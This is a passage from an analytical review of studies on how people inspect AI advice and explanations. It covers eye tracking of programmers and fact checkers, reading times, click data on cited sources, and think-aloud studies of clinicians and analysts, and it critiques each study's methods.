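Their decisions hardly changed. Participants accepted 77% of the right advice and 18% of the wrong advice, a gap of 59 points. A person who ignored the advice and was right 78% of the time would have a similar gap of 56 points, agreeing with 78% of the right advice and 22% of the wrong advice. The participants may therefore have been good at judging the advice, or they may have read the evidence and made up their own minds. The design also encouraged checking. After each claim with advice, the researchers asked whether the AI's response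 had been correct, so participants soon knew that it might not be.

Sun and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict from gaze whether a participant's decision was right. Most of the models were about 79% accurate, but always predicting "right" would have done just as well, because about 79% of all the decisions were right. The paper describes the models' accuracy as relatively reliable. A fairer measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen right decision above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 across the models trained on all three conditions. Predictions of mental load and confidence were somewhat better, with the best models just under 0.7.

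A product that tracked users' eyes and warned them when they had not checked properly would need much more accurate predictions than these. The models used summary measures, such as the number of fixations on the evidence, which do not show whether someone read the one sentence that contradicted the advice.

### Do programmers look less at AI code?

For programmers, the AI's output is usually the code itself, sometimes with comments that describe what it should do. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) cites earlier research as showing that programmers pay less attention to AI suggestions. One of the studies it cites, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), had 21 computer science students program the game Minesweeper. Each student worked for 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and for another 20 minutes with a human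 partner, typing for 10 of those minutes and watching for the other 10.

Only 15 of the eye-tracking recordings were usable. With Copilot, the students looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds. This was 16% less than when they typed with a human partner (696 milliseconds) and 12% less than when they watched the partner (664 milliseconds). Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

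The students looked at different code in each condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate how people treat AI code. They also tended to produce more code with Copilot, and people who have more text to look at in the same time will spend less time on each word. Typing code by hand also requires looking at it, even if the typist isn't checking it. Al Madi did not measure whether the students overlooked more errors with Copilot.

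More recent work suggests that a short look often means rejection. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) recorded 35 professional and student developers as AI suggestions appeared in their editors. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for 0.9 seconds on average, long enough for three or four fixations, and left more than three quarters of those unused. They therefore looked at and then used at most about one suggestion in eight. A developer who already knows what the next line should be may need only a moment to see that a suggestion is useless. The average does not show how long developers looked at the suggestions they accepted, which matters more for oversight.

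Programmers can also accept code first and check it later. Elfares and colleagues mention earlier work in which programmers delayed verification and needed more mental effort afterwards. A short look before acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness in a programmer than in a doctor about to give a drug. A short look is more worrying when the code takes effect immediately, as with the commands that coding agents ask people to approve.

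### The effect of a label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested whether people treat code differently because they believe an AI wrote it. Thirty-two software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. Human programmers wrote all the code, but labels in two of the files attributed some sections to a fictitious AI tool. To compare reviews of the same code, the researchers rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same sections with and without them.

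Participants spent longer on the labelled code, the opposite of what Al Madi's result might suggest. The effect was negligible for very short sections and grew with complexity. On six lines with nested conditions, the label added about five seconds to an average of 15. On a more complex section of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Yet 20 of the 32 participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way.

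Khojah and colleagues argue that this extra time did not make the reviews more thorough. They base this on the length of the saccades, the jumps between fixations, which did not change. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. But a reviewer who read the same lines twice would make saccades of the same length both times, and most people would call a second reading more thorough. The unchanged length shows only that participants did not read in smaller steps, so the extra time may still have made their reviews more thorough.

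Whether participants found more faults would have been a better test. The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score how many the participants detected. They also told participants in advance that they would not assess performance, which may have reduced the incentive to search.

Besides stating the code's origin, the label highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched, while others read it first to learn what the code was for. Part of the extra time may therefore come from having something to compare the code with, rather than from distrust of AI. The X-ray card also encouraged people to look back and forth, and in both cases the added text gave them something specific to check.

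Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. That could be a sensible way to check, since a test can expose a fault that a reader would miss. If researchers measured only the time spent looking at the code, these reviewers would seem careless.

### Does looking predict finding the fault?

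*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recorded participants' gaze and their success at finding and repairing errors. The 28 participants, mostly students, worked on three Java programs containing code from Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that made Copilot produce 12 bugs. They told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin.

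Participants who knew that an AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the uninformed group (p = 0.04). They also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental load. This suggests that knowing about the AI made people more careful, at least when their task was to look for errors. Elfares and colleagues cite the result as an illustration of automation bias, but that reading fits poorly. Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 said they had not realised that an AI wrote the code, so they could hardly have been deferring to it.

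Tang and colleagues calculated how much time each participant spent looking at the code relative to the comments. Participants with a higher ratio fixed slightly more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. An older study of code review, cited by Khojah and colleagues, did find that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That result is hard to interpret, since people who have noticed a bug tend to keep looking at it.

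Both groups switched often between the code and the comments, most of which were the prompts given to Copilot. One participant described matching the output to the prompt. Participants also ran the programs about 7.5 times per task and used a debugger about 2.4 times. Running a program is one of the best ways to check it and may involve very little reading. The chocolate inspectors rarely found a fault without looking at it, but a programmer can find one by seeing a wrong number in the output and only then look at the line that caused it.

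Beginners may have more trouble with both steps. According to Elfares and colleagues' summary, Prather and colleagues found that students with little confidence in their abilities were more easily misled by AI output and less able to catch their own mistakes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), an eye-tracking study of novices summarising code, reports that AI assistance changed which parts of the code they looked at, how often and how deeply. This change could help or harm them, depending on whether the AI directs them to the parts that matter.

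### The limits of gaze evidence

Eye tracking is most convincing when it shows that people did not look. A participant who never fixated the fractured bar almost certainly did not inspect it, and a developer who never looked at a suggestion did not read it. Looking is much weaker evidence of inspection, because people can look at something without noticing it (the looking-but-not-seeing effect).

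Researchers also interpret the same eye movements differently. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of detailed inspection. Elfares and colleagues built a system that treats them as a sign that a programmer is struggling. When saccades fall below a threshold length, the system alerts the AI that the code may be hard to understand. Both interpretations have support in earlier research, and each may be right for different people. Because a careful expert and a confused beginner can produce similar recordings, gaze data should be combined with another measure, such as whether the person found the error or could explain it.

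The experiments on inspectors, fact checkers and programmers had small samples, with gaze results from between 15 and 54 people, and individuals varied greatly. The chocolate inspectors ranged from those who hardly searched beyond a misplaced box to those who searched extensively. An average from 30 such people can establish a large effect, like that of the misplaced boxes, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Many participants were students, who may check differently from people who do the work every day.

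Laboratory tasks probably make people check more than they would at work. Half of the advice in the fact-checking experiment was wrong, and every program that Tang and colleagues handed out contained bugs, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also had only one task and no queue of other cases waiting. On the other hand, they had less to lose from a mistake. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), an eye-tracking experiment with 35 participants, examined how the consequences of error affect trust in AI. Researchers can rarely impose serious consequences in a laboratory. The X-ray experiment only described them, which had no detectable effect.

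People also know that the researchers are recording their eyes. Al Madi's students sat with their chins on a rest, and Khojah and colleagues kept a researcher in the room, facing away. Khojah and colleagues acknowledge that such equipment may change behaviour. Most likely, people read more diligently, so the share who look at a rationale is probably higher in a laboratory than in an office. Comparisons between conditions are safer because everyone is under the same observation. For example, the finding that misplaced boxes shorten the search does not depend on how long participants would have searched unobserved.

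The rationales in these experiments were short. Participants saw a red box, a brief suggestion or a prompt of about a sentence, and the doctors saw a few panels or a card. Readers willing to check rationales this short may not be willing to check every step of a language model's reasoning trace, which can run to several pages.

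## Clicks, reading times and hidden instructions

An explanation several paragraphs long tests people's willingness to read more than a red box or a one-sentence prompt does. Spillner and colleagues used such texts in their dropout experiment, in which 283 people each judged the records of 15 students from a Portuguese university. The records included grades, credits, family background and tuition payments. Participants answered once before and once after seeing the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15 students. They got no feedback on their accuracy after each case.

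One group of 72 saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. The others were also shown how much each entry in the record had counted for or against graduation, 74 of them through green or red highlighting, 63 through a bar chart and 74 through a text. ChatGPT wrote the texts from importance values like those in the bar charts. The one reproduced in the paper is about 270 words long.

Spillner and colleagues had planned to compare how the formats affected trust, and they assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. The data contradicted that assumption, so they wrote a paper about how participants read the explanations instead.

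### Reading times

In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds between seeing the AI's prediction and giving their final answer. This figure seems to include the group that had no explanation to read, because the median over all final answers was 5.9 seconds. It therefore overstates how often people rushed past an explanation. The researchers' statistical model separates the formats. It starts from about four seconds for a participant who has no explanation and disagrees with the AI, and it multiplies that time by a factor for each format. Applying the factors gives these rough estimates:

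| Explanation | Time compared with no explanation | AI disagreed with first choice | AI agreed with first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 s | 2 s |
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 8 s | 4 s |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 13 s | 7 s |
| Text | 4.0 times | 16 s | 9 s |

Most adults read about four words a second. In 16 seconds, they would not quite finish the first paragraph of the 270-word text, and in nine seconds they would get less than halfway through it. Some participants took several minutes, and people who skim get further, but the typical participant can't have read the whole text. The third paragraph of the reproduced example counts being male against the student. One of the main reasons for showing explanations is to expose grounds like this, but most participants probably stopped reading well before that paragraph.

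Participants took about half as long (54%) when the AI agreed with their first choice. The time fell by a similar proportion in the group without explanations, because confirming an answer is quicker than reconsidering it, so this drop alone doesn't show that participants skipped the explanation. However, agreement shortened the time by about seven seconds when an explanation was on the screen, compared with two seconds when there was none, which suggests that people read less of the explanation when the AI agreed with them.

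The comparison between formats is flawed because the researchers collected the data on texts and bar charts in a second round, after replacing the AI. In the first round, they chose the predictions themselves and then created explanations to fit them. In the second, they used a real model that they had deliberately weakened. Differences between the rounds may have affected the results, although they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in time.

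### The hidden instruction

The second round also contained the hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it (about 119 of 137) did not follow it. They had all passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, so they were not clicking at random.

The instruction appeared only in the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read the explanation. The 87% is therefore an estimate of how often people miss a sentence in an explanation they don't need. The rate would probably be lower in cases where the AI disagreed, since people spent about twice as long on those. A better test would put instructions in several explanations, including some for surprising predictions, and would ask people to do something harmless, such as ticking a box, instead of giving a wrong answer.

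However, a person and an AI can agree on a wrong answer, and then the explanation may be the only thing on the screen that could reveal the mistake. Participants abandoned only 0.68% of the answers that the AI had confirmed, so almost all shared mistakes must have gone uncorrected.

### Changing one's mind

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Text explanations and bar charts made switching much more common, while highlighting had no clear effect. Spillner and colleagues write that people were 6.5 times as likely to switch with a text as with no explanation, but 6.5 is a ratio of odds, and the odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. In their statistical model, people without experience of AI switched about 36% of the time with no explanation. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that rate to about 79%, a little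 over twice as high.

Switching to the AI's answer is useful only when the AI is right. The table below covers only cases of disagreement, so its discrimination figures are not directly comparable with those from experiments that count all advice.

| | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| No AI experience, all formats | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
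| AI experience, all formats | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

The texts persuaded people without AI experience whether the AI was right or wrong. People with AI experience were better at telling right advice from wrong with the texts, but no better than their own average across all formats. With bar charts, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

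These subgroup figures are uncertain. The overall rates imply that only about a fifth of the participants lacked AI experience, so that group's text results probably come from around 15 people. The paper gives no margins of error. The large rise in switching is more reliable than the exact gap of 3.4 points.

It isn't clear what persuaded people. Participants who spent longer on the final decision were only slightly more likely to switch, and the relationship was not statistically significant. If someone changes their mind after reading a quarter of a text, its length and confident tone may have influenced them more than its reasons. Spillner and colleagues similarly report that when they use language models themselves, they often notice that a source or a reasoning trace is present without taking in much of its content.

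### Learning as a sign of reading

Timing cannot show whether people took anything in. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by measuring learning. They reasoned that people who think about an explanation should remember some of it and do better on a related question later.

Their participants looked at pairs of meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. Every question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times among 24 shuffled questions: once to measure what the person already knew, once with some form of help and once more to see what they had learned. The measure of learning was the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

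learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who rises from 50% to 75% has gained half of what there was to gain, a score of 0.5. (If the score falls, the formula divides by the score before instead.)

Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two conditions without AI. In one, participants learned only whether their answer was correct. In the other, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering, identical to the one the AI gave.

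| Form of AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning with "correct" or "not quite" only | Learning with explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without recommendation | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of help improved people's answers while the help was on the screen. But when the AI recommended an answer along with its explanation, participants learned no more than people who had seen no explanation. This was true even when participants answered first, the order used in the dropout experiment. When the AI gave only the explanation, participants learned about as much as from feedback. They had to use the explanation to benefit from it, since the screen did not show which meal to choose.

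Gajos and Mamykina conclude that a ready-made answer lets people skip the thinking that an explanation requires. The fact that nobody confirmed the AI's advice, which may have left participants unsure whether to believe it, is a weak objection, because people learned from the AI's explanations in the third experiment and nobody confirmed those either. The layout is a more serious problem. Green arrows pointed to the recommended meal in the first two experiments and to the explanation in the third, so part of the difference may be due to where the arrows drew people's attention. Participants could also have read an explanation, seen that it fit the recommendation and forgotten it a minute later.

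The researchers repeated the third experiment with 270 new participants, all volunteers, and got the same pattern. Using only volunteers also addressed a difference in recruitment, since the first experiment had used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers.

A later experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), complicates the conclusion. In it, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. This was a related test rather than an independent replication, because Gajos was one of the researchers and the task and explanations were new. After 14 practice questions, participants answered five unaided. Those who had practised without AI got 32% right, and those who had practised with an AI that gave a recommendation and an ordinary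 explanation of its choice got 39%. The difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though a small gain may well be real.

A third group read explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a layperson would probably make. They got 47% right, significantly more than with ordinary explanations. People can evidently learn from an explanation even when it accompanies a recommendation, provided it addresses what they are likely to get wrong.

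However, they did not become better at catching errors. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58% of the time with either type of explanation. Errors were hard to catch because a wrong recommendation came with a comparison to an even worse exercise. Still, the result shows that a person can take in and remember an explanation without testing whether it is true, so learning is an incomplete measure of inspection. The nutrition experiments could not show this because their AI was never wrong.

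Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people whose median response took less than four seconds, so their results come from the more patient participants. They removed the weakest performers only from the groups with AI, which may exaggerate the gains over practising alone. The comparison between the two types of explanation does not have this second problem.

### Loan officers who prefer not to know

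These experiments showed participants the explanation whether or not they wanted it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper first circulated in 2025, let them choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000 to unemployed applicants. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), an article about the research. For each pair of applicants, the AI put one person's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both.

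*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Both figures count clicks, so fewer than 45% may have read the explanation.

Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, the second group was more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

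The gap between the two pay schemes could be innocent, since the reasons behind a 10% risk and a 90% risk add little for someone who wants the loan repaid. Chan could test this because some participants saw an irrelevant detail about the applicants instead of their race and gender. In the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), that detail was whether a phone number was odd or even. The money at stake was the same and the explanation was just as unnecessary for earning the bonus, yet the gap almost vanished. It also shrank when the screen described the explanation as purely financial, and it grew to about 10 points when the screen drew attention to checking for fairness.

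So participants cared what the explanation might reveal. If it showed that the AI had rated an applicant as riskier because of race or gender, they would have to choose between the bonus and treating the applicants fairly. Not looking let them take the bonus with less guilt. Participants who saw an explanation showing that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat both applicants equally.

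Other people did not excuse ignorance. When participants could reduce the earnings of someone who had followed the biased recommendation for profit, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to find out.

The participants were recruited online and played for a dollar. Real loan officers have more money at stake, but regulators and colleagues may later ask them what they knew, so it is hard to guess whether they would avoid explanations more or less than the participants did.

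### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned more for being right. The AI had labelled the borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants could buy an explanation that would reveal whether the gap was the reason.

Chan used a standard procedure from economics to measure how much participants valued the explanation. Each participant names the highest price they would pay, and a random draw then sets the actual price. They buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the one they named. Since the named price affects whether they buy but not what they pay, their best strategy is to be honest.

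Participants then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate, which should have made the explanation more valuable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that high-risk labels are right 90% of the time, whether they come from a gap or from something else. A participant who doesn't know about the certificate should guess "default" whatever the explanation reveals, so the explanation is worth nothing. Now suppose that borrowers who spent the gap on a certificate, and whose label came only from the gap, repay 90% of the time. If the gap is behind half of the labels, a participant who knows about the certificate but not the reason for the label will be right only 50% of the time. The explanation raises this to 90%, so if a correct guess pays $1, the explanation is now worth 40 cents.

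Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation once they knew about the certificate. They seem to have treated their own knowledge as a substitute for the AI's reasons, although combining the two would have helped them. After a short tutorial on the logic, their offers rose by 23.7%. Some of that rise may have come from the tutorial's hint that the explanation was valuable, since people tend to pick up on what a researcher wants. That hint can't explain the earlier fall, which most plausibly happened because participants didn't think the possibilities through.

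This complicates a common argument for human oversight, that people know things the AI doesn't. A doctor who knows why a patient's blood pressure is unusual may feel less need to ask what the AI based its advice on, even though that is when the answer would be most useful.

### Avoidance and inattention

An unopened explanation would look the same in a click log whether the person was avoiding bad news, misjudged the explanation's value or just didn't bother. Chan's first experiment can distinguish avoidance from the other two because it changed what people stood to lose while keeping the effort of clicking the same. If people skip more when the contents could embarrass them, some of the skipping is deliberate avoidance.

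Deliberate avoidance probably accounted for the smaller part of the skipping. Roughly half of the participants with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation, and the repayment bonus raised that share by only about nine percentage points. Some of those with a fixed bonus may also have preferred not to know, but many must have been uninterested or have decided that reading was not worth the effort. Participants in the dropout experiment had even less reason to avoid the explanations, since nothing in them threatened their pay. Their short reading times are best explained by inattention or by satisfaction with an answer they already had.

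Designers can keep an explanation always visible so that people don't have to open it, but the dropout experiment shows that people may still not read it. When a language model's reasoning is behind a button, like the optional evidence card for X-rays, people may leave it closed or open it without reading it.

### Sources cited in AI search answers

The largest body of click data from everyday use concerns links to sources. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results, and people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they repeated the searches in April to find out which links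 had appeared and counted only the first three sources. They may also have counted too many, because *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) explains that a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted towards the summary. Many searches need no checking, but checking was uncommon even in a study where it was the task. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time.

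A source link shows where a reason for believing the answer might be, but it is not a rationale because it doesn't give that reason. The linked page may not contain one either. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a test of several language models with web access in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported by their cited sources. Opening a link is evidence checking, and it requires leaving the answer to search another page. People who rarely open links might still read a reason printed in the answer.

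## What people say aloud while using AI advice

Clicks and reading times show how long someone spent on an explanation, but not what they wanted from it. To study this, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four sepsis patients taken from real hospital records. A working model that the researchers had trained on about 18,000 past patients recommended doses of fluid and of vasopressors, the class of drugs that includes noradrenaline.

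Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, the clinician saw the AI's recommendation as a plain sentence. For the third, a chart also showed the five measurements that counted most when the model grouped the patient with similar patients. For the fourth, a chart instead compared five treatments by the model's score and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from common practice, and nobody could say for certain which treatment was right.

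The explanations improved the clinicians' opinion of the AI. On seven-point scales, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with the sentence alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Their confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not differ significantly between versions. Their decisions also changed little. They matched the AI on both fluid and vasopressors about 42% of the time with every version, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. With only 24 decisions per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. The clinicians also always saw the explanations last, after some practice with the tool.

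One clinician's remarks exposed another weakness of the chart of measurements, which showed how the model had grouped the patient but not why patients in that group should get fluids. The clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would call for fluids and not vasopressors, then rejected the recommendation.

### Four ways of using the advice

From the transcripts, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour. (The "trust" of the title is the pattern they also call "rely".)

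| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Never let it change a decision | Rejected a vasopressor because the patient was probably losing fluid through high blood sugar |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others | Gave fluids first and kept the recommended vasopressor for later, in case they did not work |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it or none of it | Followed it for a patient they were unsure about, but dismissed a vasopressor dose for another |
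| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | Chose the treatment with the higher score because "the data looked pretty good" |

Even the negotiators disregarded the advice in half of their decisions. Across all four groups, the advice had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with AI, and clinicians changed their plan to match it fully in only 12. About 30 decisions matched the advice, but in most of those the clinician had evidently reached at least part of the same plan independently.

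The clinicians who ignored the advice had usually noticed it. They didn't mention it in only three of their 21 decisions. More often they criticised it and kept their own plan, and some said it had made them doubt themselves. An eye tracker would probably have recorded them as attentive to the AI, although the advice did not change their decisions.

Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help. The study's screen did not allow such checks, but they may be the main way doctors test surprising advice at work.

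### Is it good to take half the advice?

The think-aloud study could not show whether negotiation led to better treatment. Some of the same researchers examined this in a larger experiment in which physicians did not think aloud. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians cases drawn from six difficult ones. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

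Physicians who saw a single AI-recommended treatment with no explanation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Had they always followed the AI, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

When the AI's advice was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, in 38.8% of decisions. Without AI, they chose those treatments 25.5% of the time (p = 0.09). When the advice was good, they chose treatments one step away from it less often than they did without AI. Physicians also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than they would have without AI, and did so without clearly distinguishing good advice from poor.

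Moving part of the way towards bad advice helps only if a good treatment lies in that direction. In these cases one often did, because treatments close to a poor recommendation were far more likely to be optimal than those further away. There were only six cases, so that could be luck. If the right treatment were the opposite of the AI's, moving towards the AI's advice would take a doctor further from the right treatment.

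Programmers also use only part of the advice they get. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers often treated suggestions as drafts to edit. This is easier with code than with an X-ray diagnosis, which is hard to accept in part.

### Three kinds of intuition

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people come to believe that an AI is wrong. Half of their 26 participants judged from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. All participants first judged 16 cases without the AI. Then they thought aloud while judging the same cases with the AI's predictions, ten of which were right.

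For eight of the cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation, which used bars or highlighted words to show how much each item had counted. For the other eight, they saw an example-based explanation, which showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants' reasons for overriding the AI drew on three kinds of intuition. Some had a strong view of the answer, like one who knew that truck drivers can earn well and ignored the prediction. Some had views about which features should matter, and objected when the explanation gave too much weight to age or highlighted a meaningless word. Others had beliefs about the AI's limits, for instance that it might be biased by gender or had just failed on two similar people.

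The two types of explanation had very different results. The income task had only two possible answers, so the paper's counts yield exact acceptance rates:

| Income task | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Discrimination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before seeing the AI | 73% | 59% | 14 points | 61% |
| With feature-based explanations | 86% | 82% | 4 points | 61% |
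| With example-based explanations | 91% | 62% | 29 points | 71% |

Only 13 people did this task, but accuracy on the biographies followed a similar pattern, at 60% for people working alone, 64% with feature-based explanations and 71% with example-based ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Their experiment can't establish that, because nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, and the predictions alone might have caused the overreliance. Their evidence for a difference between the two types of explanation is stronger.

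Participants' comments help explain that difference. Highlighting changed how they read the biographies. One described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more, and another said the highlights made them think less. Participants with no strong view of the answer examined the explanation more closely, so their decisions would look the most careful in gaze or timing data, but they tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong.

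Participants sometimes followed wrong advice even after finding fault with its explanation. In ten biography cases, participants who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction with highlighted words. In four of those cases, they had said they disagreed with the explanation. Participants also rejected correct predictions over small quibbles about a feature's weight, much as the chocolate inspectors rejected a correct verdict over a misplaced box.

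The examples helped mainly by revealing the AI's past mistakes. When the AI was wrong about the case and had also been wrong about both similar people, participants answered correctly 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong about the case but had been right about both similar people, they answered correctly only nine times out of 33. In this experiment, the AI's prediction was always wrong when it had been wrong about both similar people, but in ordinary use it would sometimes be right. Participants also didn't need to understand the AI's reasoning to use its past mistakes as a warning, and they got no such warning when the AI failed on a case unlike its earlier failures.

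Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which type of explanation helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations, seven had performed better with examples. There was a similar mismatch between doctors' gaze and their ratings.

### Reading to confirm

People often look at an explanation after they have formed a view, and what they say aloud can reveal that order. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, and each one came with a comment describing it in English.

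In 31 of 50 judgements, the programmers first read English text, either the comment or the program's documentation, and then read the code to confirm their understanding. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the assertion and used the example to confirm their suspicion. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right, although this sort of check would catch a plausible error.

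In a separate experiment, 86 programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Accurate comments increased their time on the task by about 20 seconds without a detectable gain in accuracy. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, again with no gain in accuracy.

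Programmers can check code without an explanation. In a survey reported in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of respondents described checking code by running it, 19.4% by reading it and 2.8% by asking the AI to explain it.

Doctors also use AI to confirm their plans. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 doctors in specialist intensive care training think aloud about complex sepsis cases. When doctors agreed with the AI, it most often matched a plan they already had, and this made them more confident. When a recommendation surprised them, some doctors came up with their own medical justification for it and then followed the recommendation. This takes thought, but it defends the advice more than it tests it. The study did not score the decisions, so it can't show how often such justifications were sound.

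A list of a patient's unusual features did send doctors back to the evidence, but the researchers observed no influence from a list of the features that the patient shared with similar patients, which was much like an ordinary explanation. One patient's unusual features included past heart valve disease, which would be a reason not to give much fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the disease had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar preference among clinicians who assess videos of infants for signs of cerebral palsy. They wanted the system to mark the parts of the video that they should watch again, not to give the technical explanations that the developers had expected them to want.

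Crime analysts did the most thorough checking in these studies. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency over 16 sessions, noting their comments and recording their gaze and clicks. The AI ranked offences by the probability that the offender in a given crime had also committed them, and coloured cells showed what had contributed to each score. A separate table, which did not use AI, listed the offender's behaviour in each crime. The analysts opened this table 279 times, nearly always to compare one crime from the ranking with the given crime. But one analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions, for less than 20 seconds.

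The analysts also noticed that a chart comparing the crimes on the AI's features showed incorrect data. The researchers had not planted this error and had to discard the chart's results. So people can catch a defective explanation, at least when they are specialists who typically have 75 to 120 minutes per crime.

### How talking changes the task

All these samples were small. The "rely" pattern rests on two clinicians, and the finding about unusual features rests on five doctors.

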